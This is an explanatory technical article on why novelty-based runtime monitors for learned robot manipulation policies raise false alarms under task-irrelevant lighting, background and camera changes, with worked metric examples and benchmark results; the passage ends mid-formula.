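# False alarms from task-irrelevant visual change in learned manipulation policies

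## What counts as a false alarm when a robot's surroundings look different?

A manipulation policy is a program that turns camera images and readings of the robot's own position into motions of an arm and gripper. Many current policies learn this from recorded examples and can fail in conditions the examples did not cover. Developers often add a runtime monitor, a second program that checks each run and stops the robot or calls a person if the run seems to be going wrong. One common kind, the novelty detector, scores how far the current observation is from reference data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A new lamp or a different tablecloth can trigger a false alarm, which is an alarm raised even though the robot would have finished its task.

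### How a policy learns, and why it gets a monitor

Most manipulation policies learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through the task, often by remote control. Each recording of this, called a demonstration, contains camera images and the sequence of motions. In the data that *LA4VLA* (2026) describes, it also contains a written instruction stating the goal. Training adjusts a neural network until it can take the images from a moment in a demonstration and output roughly the motion that came next.

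Suppose a robot learns to put a mug on a shelf from 50 demonstrations, all filmed at one bench under one ceiling light. The recordings don't label the mug as important or the light as unimportant, so the network can learn to use any regularity in the pixels that helps predict the robot's motion.

Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the policy as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$. The observation $o_t$ contains the images, the instruction and the robot's state at time $t$. $A_t$ is an action chunk, a short sequence of future motions that the policy produces at once. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, and the policy then computes another from new images. A rollout is one attempt at the task, from start to success or failure.

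A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy of this type. Its developers start with a network pretrained on images and text from the web, then train it to output robot actions. Kadam and Parsa trace the term to a model called RT-2 and say that a later one, π0, was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Developers usually then train the model again for a particular robot or task, as *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) describes. The reference data that the detector uses to judge novelty can be far narrower than the policy's training data. For example, a lamp may be unlike anything in the detector's few dozen reference runs at one bench, even though the policy's pretraining covered rooms with many kinds of lighting.

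A monitor is useful because a policy outputs a chunk of actions for any image, including one it cannot handle. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) point out in *EqC* that this output gives little indication of whether the behaviour is still reliable. A timely alert lets the robot stop, backtrack or ask for help. In *SAFE* (2025), an alarm either aborts the task or brings in a human to take over. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025), the robot responds in stages, first pausing, then shifting its position slightly, and finally resetting to a safe state.

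Ideally the monitor would learn what failure looks like, but provoking failures endangers the robot and its surroundings, and there are too many ways to fail to collect examples of them all (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*). Successful runs are much easier to collect, so *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) learns from successes alone and treats failure detection as a search for out-of-distribution (OOD) observations, meaning observations unlike the reference data. Many such detectors compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a network computes from an image before choosing an action. All of these detectors use unfamiliarity as a proxy for failure, though either can occur without the other.

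### Four cases

Römer and colleagues sort rollouts by outcome and by whether the experimenters had changed the scene. For the mug robot, with a new desk lamp as the change, the cases look like this:

| | Rollout succeeds | Rollout fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar image** | Old light, mug reaches the shelf. No alarm needed. | Old light, mug slips from the gripper. A novelty detector can easily miss this. |
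| **Unfamiliar image** | New lamp, mug reaches the shelf. This is benign novelty, and an alarm is false. | New lamp, glare spoils the grasp. An alarm is correct. |

The difficult cases are the two in which familiarity and outcome disagree, and Zhang and colleagues cite both. A policy may handle an unfamiliar scene unaided, which makes a human takeover unnecessary and disruptive, and runs in ordinary scenes often fail because of slipping contact, hidden objects or accumulated small errors. A useful failure score should therefore be lower for a successful run under a new lamp than for a run that drops a mug under the old light. A score that measures only novelty won't necessarily rank them this way.

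An unfamiliar but successful run in the bottom-left cell involves a false alarm only if the detector goes off, and false alarms can also occur during ordinary successful runs. In the bottom-right cell, an alarm can be counted as correct by coincidence. If the lamp is new and the mug slips because the handle is wet, the alarm counts as correct even though the lamp did not contribute to the failure.

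Benign novelty includes more than harmless visual change. The changed scenes in Römer and colleagues' experiments had blocks of different sizes, target boxes in new places and a rope in a new starting shape, all of which alter the physical task. A task-irrelevant visual change, as used here, changes the image but not the objects the robot must handle, the goal, the physics or the test for success.

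### Counting the alarms

Suppose the mug robot makes 100 attempts under the new lamp and succeeds in 80 of them. The detector raises an alarm in 20 of the 80 successes and 15 of the 20 failures.

The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts with an alarm, here 20 out of 80, or 25%. Some papers instead report the true-negative rate, which is one minus the false-alarm rate, or 75%. Alarm precision is the share of alarmed rollouts that end in failure, here 15 out of 35, or about 43%.

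Precision can fall while the false-alarm rate stays the same. Suppose a better policy succeeds 96 times out of 100, and the detector still alarms in a quarter of the successes and three quarters of the failures. The detector now raises 24 false alarms and 3 correct ones. The false-alarm rate is still 25%, but precision, which an operator answering the alarms would notice first, has dropped to 11% because there are fewer failures to catch.

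Both figures also depend on when a rollout counts as having raised an alarm. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran a failure predictor on simulated rollouts with altered inputs. After sixty actions, the predictor's score was above the alarm threshold in 12.5% of the rollouts that went on to succeed, but it had crossed the threshold at least once by then in 50.7% of them. If the robot halts at the first alarm, the larger figure applies.

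AUROC does not require a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random failed rollout above a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means every failure scores above every success. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

A high AUROC can reflect how long runs last rather than how well a monitor detects failure, though. In the simulated rollouts that Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) used in *RESCUE*, every failure ran to the 220-step time limit, so a score that only counted elapsed steps, in chunks, reached an AUROC of 1.000. One of their real monitors tracks how long the robot's hand has gone without much movement. Its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when they compared only the early part of each run.

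A working detector still needs a threshold, usually set by conformal calibration. For example, an engineer could record the highest novelty score in each of 19 successful rollouts under the old light, then set the threshold at the second-highest of those 19 scores. If the next successful rollout is of the same kind, its own highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top two, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10%. *SAFE* and Römer and colleagues also use thresholds that vary during a rollout, since scores tend to drift as a task proceeds.

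Römer and colleagues prove their bound only for successful rollouts "of the same kind" as the calibration runs, meaning drawn from the same distribution. The new lamp breaks that condition, so the false-alarm rate could be 10% or 100% without contradicting the proof. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses failure detection under this mismatch between source data and deployment. False-alarm rates can also exceed their target without a deliberate change of scene. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tuned their thresholds to a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data, but on held-out data the hand-movement monitor raised alarms in about 7% of successful rollouts, and a detector trained on a VLA's internal features averaged 26.5%. Neither is a novelty detector, but the problem affects any score with a cut-off.

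### Irrelevant to the task, or irrelevant to the policy?

The lamp is irrelevant to the task because it doesn't change the mug's weight or the shelf's position, and a person doing the job would not care about it. Whether it changes a robot's result, however, depends on the robot's policy. A robot trained under a single light may drop the mug where one trained under many lights does not. An alarm on the first robot would then be correct, even though the change is task-irrelevant for both.

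*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) calls a shift task-irrelevant if it does not hurt performance. It counts new environments $\mathcal{D}'$ as out-of-distribution (OOD) only if $C_{\mathcal{D}'}(\pi) > C_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi)$, where $C$ is the expected cost of the policy $\pi$, such as its rate of failed grasps, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the training distribution. In the paper's example, a drone's policy is insensitive to colour and lighting, so repainted rooms should not trigger the detector, but denser obstacles should. Because the definition depends on the policy, the same repainting might count as OOD for another policy. The definition also concerns an average over environments, whereas a false alarm occurs in a single rollout.

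A policy can depend on parts of the background that are not among the task's objects, such as a table edge. In *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained policies on six simulated tasks with varied camera positions. A standard imitation policy did worse on all six tasks when the arrangement of the robot, table and floor varied than when it was fixed. Their explanation is that policies without camera information often infer the camera's position from the static background.

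An intermediate approach is to ask whether the change affects the network's output. In *TASTE*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) contrast detectors that flag any departure from the training data with their own method, which weights a departure by the model's sensitivity to it. They tested it on image benchmarks, not robots. For a robot, sensitivity is more relevant than novelty, but it does not determine whether the task succeeds. A lamp can shift the gripper's path by a centimetre without preventing the mug from reaching the shelf.

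### The moved camera

If the camera moves half a metre to the left, the mug, the shelf and the goal stay where they are. The change is therefore task-irrelevant by the definition above, as long as the mug is still in view. But it is a harder case than the new lamp because moving the camera, unlike changing the lamp, changes how the mug's position in the image corresponds to its position relative to the arm.

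*Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) states the assumption that when two cameras record the same physical state, the correct action is the same for both images, because commands are given in coordinates fixed to the robot's base. Only the mapping from pixels to motion differs between the views. The assumption fails for systems that express actions in the camera's coordinates, because the correct output then changes with the view.

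Whether an alarm is false also depends on what the policy receives as input. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) proposes giving the policy the camera's position, so that a new view becomes a new measurement of the same scene rather than a new task. A policy trained from one fixed view without that information may be unable to correct for a camera move. *ViewPACT* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured 3.1% success for ordinary imitation of this kind on real robots. For such a policy, an alarm after a camera move is therefore much less likely to be false than the word "task-irrelevant" suggests.

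Many robots also have a wrist camera, which moves with the arm and whose view barely changes when the scene camera is moved. Huang and colleagues tested one policy that uses both cameras on tasks where the scene camera had been displaced. The policy still solved two thirds of the tasks with the scene image blacked out, but almost none with the wrist image blacked out. In that case, a detector that scores the scene image would be reacting to an input the policy can often do without.

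### The outcome that an alarm hides

A false alarm is an alarm in a rollout that would have succeeded without intervention. If the robot stops and a person takes over, the log doesn't show whether the robot would have succeeded. To learn whether the alarm was false, someone has to record it and let the robot continue.

Most studies therefore score alarms offline. *SAFE* first ran the policy without interruption, labelled each rollout a success or a failure, and then computed when a detector would have raised an alarm. Zhang and colleagues also compare alarms with the final outcomes of completed rollouts, as do Zhu and colleagues. This gives a clean false-alarm rate, but precision is harder to interpret because it depends on the proportion of rollouts that fail. Zhang and colleagues' real-robot test of block stacking used 25 successes and 25 failures. The same detector would have much lower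 precision on a robot that fails one time in twenty.

A simulator allows a more direct check of whether the robot would have succeeded if it had continued. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the complete state of the robot and policy at the end of every action chunk, restored it later, and ran the rest of the attempt several times with small random disturbances to the arm. The share of runs that succeed gives an estimate of the probability of success from that point. Of 66 rollouts that one VLA had failed, 14 contained a point from which continuing had at least an even chance of success, by a deliberately cautious estimate. An offline count would treat an alarm at any of those points as correct. A physical robot and its surroundings can't be restored to an earlier state in this way, so a hardware test yields one outcome per alarm, and only when the experimenters leave the robot running.

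## Why do novelty detectors react to lighting and backgrounds?

Engineers fit a novelty detector to successful runs, so whatever stayed constant across those runs becomes part of what counts as normal. If all 50 of the mug robot's demonstrations took place under one lamp, they cover many mug positions but almost no variation in lighting. How strongly the detector reacts to a new lamp depends on which numbers it scores and how it measures their distance from the reference data.

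### From the room to the embedding

A change in lighting or background can trigger a novelty detector only if it alters the image. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), a test of four policies on a low-cost arm, the room light fell to about one eleventh of its original level, but the recorded images were barely darker because the cameras compensated, so a novelty detector would have had little to react to. Cameras can't compensate for everything, though. Moving a lamp to the other side of the bench shifts the shadows and highlights, and adjusting the exposure doesn't remove the color of a red tablecloth.

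A detector that scores raw pixels is the most exposed to such changes. New lighting alters nearly every pixel, and a new tablecloth alters all the pixels of the table, which usually fills far more of the image than the mug does. Many detectors therefore score an embedding. It can come from the policy itself or from a frozen general encoder, a network such as CLIP that is pretrained on a large collection of images and not adjusted for the robot. Römer and colleagues chose the policy's embedding, arguing that anomalies there indicate failure better than anomalies in the raw observations do.

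Using the policy's embedding to detect novelty is sensible because training favours information that helps the policy pick actions. But this reasoning is weak for anything that never varied in the demonstrations. An encoder that ignores the lamp and one that responds strongly to it can fit demonstrations recorded under one lamp equally well, so training doesn't determine how far the embedding will move under a new lamp.

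Zhu and colleagues measured how much information about the surroundings remains in the embeddings of OpenVLA, a widely studied VLA. They averaged its embeddings over the whole first image, added the averaged embedding of the instruction, and trained a simple classifier to tell familiar scenes from altered ones. They tested it on tasks held out of training. The classifier wrongly flagged 6.2% of familiar scenes. It caught 100% of camera changes, 91% of background changes and 72.5% of lighting changes, but only 61% of changes to the layout of the objects. These results show that a large policy's embedding can contain clear information about backgrounds and lighting, in this case clearer than its information about the objects' positions. They don't predict how a novelty detector would behave, because the classifier was trained on labelled examples of each kind of change.

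### Distances to the reference data

The simplest embedding score is a distance to the nearest cluster of familiar embeddings. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, used a version that later papers call PCA-kmeans. It first applies principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions along which the reference embeddings vary most. It then groups the shortened embeddings into clusters with the k-means algorithm. For a new embedding $z$, the score is the straight-line distance to the nearest cluster centre:

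$$s(z) = \min_j \lVert Pz - c_j \rVert_2$$

Here $P$ is the PCA projection and $c_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$. Liu and colleagues took their embeddings from a frozen world model, a network that predicts what the robot will see next. They trained it to reconstruct camera images so that its embeddings would retain the fine visual detail that precise manipulation needs. An embedding that can reconstruct the whole image presumably also retains the shadows and the tablecloth.

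PCA could filter out the effect of a new lamp if the light never varied in the reference data, because PCA keeps only the directions along which that data varied most. But one number in an embedding rarely corresponds to one cause, so a new lamp or background can also shift the embedding along the directions PCA keeps. When this happens, every frame of the run is away from the familiar clusters, including frames in which the robot is behaving correctly.

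The Mahalanobis distance keeps all the directions and adjusts each for how much it normally varies:

$$d^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the new embedding, $\mu$ is the mean of the reference embeddings, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the features are independent, the formula divides each feature's deviation from its mean by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results, and adds them up.

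Suppose the mug robot's embedding has two independent, normally distributed features. The first tracks the mug's position and has a standard deviation of 1. The second tracks the lighting and has a standard deviation of 0.1, because every demonstration used the same lamp. With two such features, 99% of reference observations have a squared Mahalanobis distance below 9.21, so the engineer sets the threshold there.

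Suppose someone changes the lamp and the lighting feature moves by 0.5. The squared distance is $(0.5/0.1)^2 = 25$, and the detector raises an alarm. If the lamp is unchanged but the mug is 2.5 units from its usual position, the squared distance is $(2.5/1)^2 = 6.25$, and the detector does not raise an alarm.

| Change | Squared straight-line distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance, one lamp in the data | Squared Mahalanobis distance, varied light in the data |
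|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting moves by 0.5 | 0.25 | 25 (alarm) | 1 |
| Mug moves by 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

The last column shows the scores if the demonstrations had included varied lighting, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The same lamp change now scores 1, well inside the normal range. The score drops only because the recorded lighting varied more. The lamp, the mug and the policy's ability to cope with either could be identical in both cases.

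With one lamp in the data, a lighting change of about 0.3 triggers an alarm, while the mug has to move by about 3. The formula is designed to behave this way. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) describes the same steeper rise in the score along directions that vary little in normal operation, which helps detect when a normally steady factory reading starts to drift. In robot data, a reading may be steady only because nobody moved the lamp during recording.

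Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found a similar pattern in a real network, though one that classifies photographs rather than controlling a robot. Its final embedding had 512 directions. The nine with the most variance gave 94.1% classification accuracy, the same as all 512, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%. But when Kamoi and Kobayashi used the Mahalanobis distance to detect images from an unfamiliar data set, the 503 low-variance directions gave an AUROC of 0.94, as good as the full distance, compared with 0.88 for the top nine.

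Most of the novelty detection therefore came from directions that were nearly useless for the network's own task. Such a detector can be excellent at recognizing unfamiliar images and still be a poor predictor of whether the network will answer correctly. For PCA-kmeans, the 0.88 result also suggests that discarding the low-variance directions weakens the reaction to unfamiliar images without removing it.

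### Scores from trained networks

Random network distillation (RND) replaces the explicit distance with a copying exercise between two networks. The target network $g$ has random weights that never change, so its outputs are arbitrary but repeatable. Engineers train the predictor network $f$ to copy those outputs on data from successful runs. The score is the gap between the two, for example

$$s(x) = \lVert f(x) - g(x) \rVert_2^2$$

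The predictor matches its target closely on inputs like those in training. On other inputs, training has not corrected its errors, so the gap between its output and the target tends to be larger. A new lamp or tablecloth can widen this gap for the same reason a misplaced mug can, and we can't tell from the gap's size which change matters to the task.

RND's response also depends on its input. Römer and colleagues place the policy's frozen encoder at the front of both networks. The score can't change if that encoder gives the same embedding under the old and new lamps, but if the embedding changes, the score can rise even when the policy's actions are still good. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, which presents the FAIL-Detect framework, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues include a version of RND that also receives the planned action chunk. Its score can rise because the image looks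 different, because the lamp has altered the robot's plan, or both.

FAIL-Detect's best-performing score, logpZO, uses a flow model, which learns a continuous path from each familiar observation to a point in standard Gaussian noise. At runtime the detector follows the learned path from the current observation $O_t$ to its end point $Z_{O_t}$ and computes the squared length $\lVert Z_{O_t} \rVert_2^2$ as the score. Familiar observations should end up where the noise is dense, and unfamiliar ones further out. Each observation covers the two most recent time steps and consists of image features from the policy's own encoder and the robot's state. For a towel-folding task, this came to 4,176 numbers.

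If the features in the two-feature example are independent and Gaussian in the reference data, logpZO's flow can turn them into standard noise by dividing each feature's deviation from its mean by its standard deviation. The squared length of the result equals the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the lamp change scores 25 again. Real embeddings have more complicated distributions, which a flow can fit, but it still has to stretch narrow directions to match the spread of the noise. Changes in a feature that barely varied in the reference data are therefore likely to be magnified here too.

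Flow models can also fail to flag unusual images. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret point out in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) that related models often give anomalous images a higher likelihood than normal ones. A new lamp could therefore cause a false alarm in one system and go unnoticed in another.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) also uses a squared length in noise space as its score, but gives the flow the preceding images and the robot's commanded motions as context. The score therefore measures how well the current image follows from those images and motions. A lamp that was already on in the preceding images need not count as novel, although the flow has no training data for that lighting and could still handle it badly.

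The last common score is reconstruction error. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and redraws it from that code. Engineers train it on normal images and use the difference between the original and the redrawn version as the novelty score. When they compare the two pixel by pixel, a small change across the whole image can outweigh a large change in a small area. For example, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a new lamp might brighten every pixel of a 224 by 224 image by 0.05. If the autoencoder doesn't reproduce that change, the summed squared error rises by about 125. A dropped mug that leaves an error of 0.5 on each of 400 pixels adds only 100.

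Reconstruction error can be an unreliable novelty score because autoencoders often reconstruct unfamiliar images well, which keeps the error low. Rolland and colleagues tested an autoencoder on BotFails, their data set of ten household and industrial tasks. Its AUROC for telling anomalous frames from normal ones was 0.50, no better than guessing. On a soldering task carried out by a learned policy, its AUROC was 0.81, close to the 0.83 of logpZO.

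### Why a calibrated threshold does not help

The promise of conformal calibration can be written as

$$P(\text{alarm at any time} \mid \text{success under the calibration conditions}) \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the chosen false-alarm rate, such as 5%. A success under a new lamp does not meet the condition, whether the threshold varies during the rollout, as in FAIL-Detect, or stays constant, as in the simulated tests in *VLA-FAIL* (2026).

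In the two-feature example, collecting a thousand more successes under the old lamp would only make the estimate of the 9.21 threshold more precise. Nearly every observation under the new lamp would still score above it. The engineer could stop these alarms by raising the threshold above 25, but then the mug could move by almost 5 units without an alarm. Adding up scores over a short time window, as Römer and colleagues do, can suppress an isolated spike, but it wouldn't suppress the alarms from the new lamp, which stays on for the whole run.

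*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) shows that a low false-alarm rate in familiar conditions may not hold in unfamiliar ones. In its simulated task, two mobile robots close a box. The detectors used embedding-similarity scores from one of three encoders: the policy's own, CLIP, or ResNet, a pretrained image network. Their thresholds were the 95th percentile of scores from 50 rollouts in familiar conditions. With familiar boxes, the detectors raised no alarm in 95% to 98% of successful runs, as intended. With boxes of unfamiliar dimensions, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, but all three detectors raised an alarm in every successful run, a true-negative rate of 0.00.

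Slower runs may explain some of this, since Agia and colleagues add up the scores over the whole rollout. The experiment still shows that a detector can meet its target in familiar conditions and flag every success outside them. But it changed the size of the box, which is a physical change, so it does not show how a detector would react to a new lamp.

The promise also applies to whole rollouts only if the engineer calibrates on whole rollouts. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) sets a threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from individual time steps. In unaltered scenes, its best monitor, a classifier trained on OpenVLA's internal activations, was in a warning state for 2.6% of steps but still produced 3.3 separate warnings per episode. Mahato and Ren call the threshold a calibration rule, not a safety guarantee.

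One remedy is to recalibrate with successes collected under the new lamp. This restores the bound for that lamp but can make the detector less sensitive. If the light fluctuates as little under the new lamp as before, and the engineer keeps the old reference mean and standard deviations, the 99% threshold rises from 9.21 to about 55. The mug then has to move by roughly 5.5 units to trigger an alarm on its own, compared with about 3 under the old lamp.

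Adding the new runs to the reference data addresses the problem more directly, because it changes what counts as normal. Liu and colleagues do this by recomputing the clusters from all the data gathered so far after each round of deployment. Either way, somebody first has to run the robot under the new lamp and find out which runs succeed.

### What FAIL-Detect was tested on

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and two tasks with a real two-armed robot, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5%. In simulation, the robots placed a nut on a peg, moved a can between bins, passed a hammer from one arm to the other and assembled a tool frame. To create unfamiliar conditions, the researchers raised the external camera by 10 cm partway through the run, as if someone had bumped it. The main policies' success rates fell from 77–98% to 53–84%.

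One real task was to fold a red towel. In the unfamiliar version, the towel started crumpled with a blue spatula beside it, and the policy succeeded in 58% of 50 attempts, compared with 96% normally. The other task was to stand a fallen cup upright and wipe up the spill. Success fell from 82% to 40% when the researchers replaced the white and grey towels used in training with a green one. In another test, a person pulled the red towel out of place after the first fold. Xu and colleagues treat this as a difficult but familiar case because the demonstrations sometimes include such recoveries.

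FAIL-Detect's results give no direct estimate of false alarms from lighting or background changes, because no condition changed either one alone. Only the camera bump was purely visual in the sense used here, and a moved camera is a harder case than a new lamp. The green towel was close to a purely visual change, but the robot has to handle the towel. The spatula condition did not isolate the effect of an irrelevant object, because the towel next to the spatula was also crumpled.

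Xu and colleagues mainly report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm. It averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Both figures use the best-performing score in each test, so an engineer who had to pick one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy. In simulation, logpZO ranked among the top three scores in 11 of 16 comparisons and RND in 10. PCA-kmeans ranked in the top three in only 3 and never came first. It also did poorly in Römer and colleagues' comparison, where it left only 24% of successful runs without an alarm.

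Thresholds calibrated only in familiar conditions worked well in simulation, even after the camera bump, so a purely visual change does not always produce many false alarms. On the real robot, however, most scores did worse in the unfamiliar conditions, and at times the true-negative rate was close to zero because the detector flagged most runs, successful or not.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the successful runs in unfamiliar conditions were of lower quality. The robot was often slow or jittery, and they think some of these runs should perhaps count as failures. If so, the detector was partly reacting to poor execution and not to the look of the towel. The experiment can't separate these causes, because the image and the robot's behaviour changed together.

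They also tried calibrating thresholds on successful runs from the unfamiliar setting. For the crumpled towel they had 17 such runs, and used 4 to set the average score curve and 13 to set the width of the band around it. Thirteen runs are too few to guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5%, because even with the threshold at the highest of the 13 scores, the next comparable success has a 1 in 14 chance of exceeding it, or about 7%.

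Xu and colleagues also observed that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple information about the robot's state, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the visual features. They list this as a limitation because it can hide visual signs of failure. But a score that depends little on the image is also less affected by visual changes such as a new lamp, which may help explain why the camera bump did so little harm.

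BotFails includes more of the missing visual changes. A person performed its tasks by remote control, and its harmless anomalies include an unknown object in the scene and someone walking in the background. Rolland and colleagues, who propose a detector that matches image patches to reference frames by optimal transport, first counted the detection of any anomaly as correct, even a harmless one. By that standard, logpZO reached an AUROC of 0.65, below their method's 0.71 but above the other scores. When they counted only detections of real failures as correct, they found that FAIL-Detect raised too many alarms because it could not tell failures from harmless deviations.

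## How well do manipulation policies cope with visual change?

The better a policy copes with visual change, the more of the alarms set off by a new lamp or tablecloth will be false. In simulation, several recent large policies complete about 95% of tasks under new lighting or against a new background. They do much worse when the camera moves. Some earlier policies fail under almost any visual change.

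### Early tests, one change at a time

In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested a policy on a real robot, changing one visual factor at a time. The policy, trained on more than 115,000 demonstrations, had to pick up a named object, such as a Pepsi can, from among others on a counter. It succeeded in 91.7% of attempts in the original setting, 88.9% with a new background behind the counter, 83.3% under coloured lights that cast new shadows, and 80.6% with unfamiliar objects nearby. A new surface on the counter cut success to 52.8%, and a new camera angle cut it to 45.8%.

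With 12 attempts per new setting and two or three settings per factor, the differences among the three milder changes could easily be chance. The drops for the counter surface and the camera are less likely to be. Xie and colleagues used the same patterned paper on the background and the counter, so the pattern itself can't explain why changing the counter hurt performance so much more. They suggest the cause is the training data, which included many backgrounds but only three tables and one camera angle. In their simulated tasks, policies trained in 5 environments lost up to 40 percentage points when a factor changed, while those trained in 100 lost under 10 points for every factor.

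*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 20 simulated tasks and 14 factors. The policies learned from 100 demonstrations per task, none of which included the changes. A single change typically cut success by 30% to 50%, and the most damaging were distractor objects and changes to the handled object's colour and the lighting. One policy's success fell little or not at all when distractors were added. Its image encoder had been pretrained on 4.5 million everyday images, and Pumacay and colleagues suggest that the clutter in those images helped.

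They also repeated four of the tasks on a real robot arm, with 3D-printed copies of the simulated objects. The simulated results accounted for 74% to 94% of the variation in the real ones when the change was to lighting colour, table colour, background texture or distractors, but only about half when it was to table texture or camera position.

### LIBERO-Plus

Most recent figures for individual factors come from *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a simulated benchmark built from an older one called LIBERO. *LIBERO-Plus* contains 10,030 altered versions of LIBERO's 40 tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Developers usually train a policy on the unaltered demonstrations and then run it once on each altered version.

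Four of the seven factors are purely visual:

- **Lighting:** the colour and direction of the light, the highlights on objects, and whether there are shadows.
- **Background:** new textures on the walls, floor or tabletop.
- **Image noise:** several kinds of blur, fog, and the distortion of looking through patterned glass.
- **Camera:** a scene camera up to twice as far away, moved around the scene by 15° to 75°, or turned by 2° to 10°.

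The other three factors are the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction and the layout of the objects. The layout factor includes both added distractors and shifts in the target's position, so only part of it is task-irrelevant.

Several later papers ran these tests on newer policies. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested π0.5, the successor to π0. *RoboSeed* (2026) evaluated the VLA ABot-M0. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) introduced a policy called MCF-Proto, and *ΔWAM* (2026) introduced one built around a world model. The table gives the share of tasks each policy completed.

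| Policy | Lighting | Background | Camera | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 8.1% | 34.8% | 0.8% | Fei and colleagues |
| π0 | 85.0% | 81.4% | 13.8% | Fei and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 88.7% | 93.3% | 56.4% | Fei and colleagues |
| π0.5 | 96.2% | 96.0% | 48.5%* | Li and colleagues |
| MCF-Proto | 98.3% | 93.3% | 69.7% | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* |
| ABot-M0 | 94.9% | 94.1% | 65.7% | *RoboSeed* |
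| ΔWAM | 86.8% | 94.1% | 60.9% | *ΔWAM* |

*On a different set of camera positions from the other rows.

On the unaltered tasks, OpenVLA completed 76.5%, π0 94.2%, OpenVLA-OFT 97.1% and ABot-M0 96.8%. New lighting or backgrounds therefore lowered ABot-M0's success rate by only two or three percentage points.

Image noise lowers success somewhat more. OpenVLA completed 15.2% of the noisy tasks, π0 79.0%, MCF-Proto 84.0% and π0.5 93.5%. Fei and colleagues found that distractors reduced success only slightly for five of their ten policies, including π0. Moving the target object reduced success much more.

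Reported success rates for π0 vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues, for example, list 79.6% for lighting and 78.5% for backgrounds, which match a preliminary analysis by Fei and colleagues. For the final benchmark, Fei and colleagues removed versions that all or most of their test policies could solve and rebalanced the rest. π0's success rates for lighting and backgrounds are slightly higher in the final benchmark. Removing easy cases should have lowered them, so the rebalancing evidently affected them too.

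The disturbances in different columns also aren't matched in size, since no common scale relates a coloured lamp to a 40° camera move. *RoboSeed* similarly warns about differences in difficulty between the factors. A small camera move could do less harm than an extreme change of lighting.

### Why OpenVLA does so badly

Large pretrained policies can still fail under visual change. OpenVLA has about 7 billion parameters and learned from more than 970,000 robot runs before its training on LIBERO, yet it completed only 8.1% of tasks under new lighting. *StarVLA-α* (2026) describes a policy that did well under changes of lighting, background and layout after training only on standard LIBERO, and attributes this to the policy's pretrained vision-language network. OpenVLA also has such a network, so that can't be the whole explanation.

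OpenVLA-OFT starts from the same pretrained weights as OpenVLA but completed 88.7% of the tasks under new lighting. Unlike OpenVLA, it was later trained to output a whole chunk of continuous motions at once, and it also receives images from a wrist camera. Fei and colleagues tested a version without the wrist camera, and it still completed 76.8%, so most of the improvement over OpenVLA seems to come from the later training.

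A wrist camera helps more with some visual changes than with others. Adding one raised success from 10.4% to 56.4% when the scene camera moved, and from 49.9% to 75.8% under image noise. With new backgrounds, the policy completed about 93% of tasks with or without it. Fei and colleagues also blacked out the scene camera on three policies that have a wrist camera, and the policies still completed 43% to 67% of tasks. The wrist camera sits close to the objects, and Fei and colleagues argue that its view changes less under new lighting.

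### Why a moved camera is harder

Suppose a camera looks straight down at the bench and each pixel covers 2 mm. If someone slides the camera 5 cm to the left, the mug appears 25 pixels further to the right. A policy that has learned a fixed relation between pixels and positions will reach 5 cm to the right of the mug, even if it recognises the mug correctly.

Li and colleagues tested whether this is what goes wrong. They gave π0.5 one human demonstration per task for the new viewpoint and left nearly all of the network unchanged. The only adjustment was to the image embeddings $F$:

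$$\hat{F} = (1+\gamma)\odot F + \beta$$

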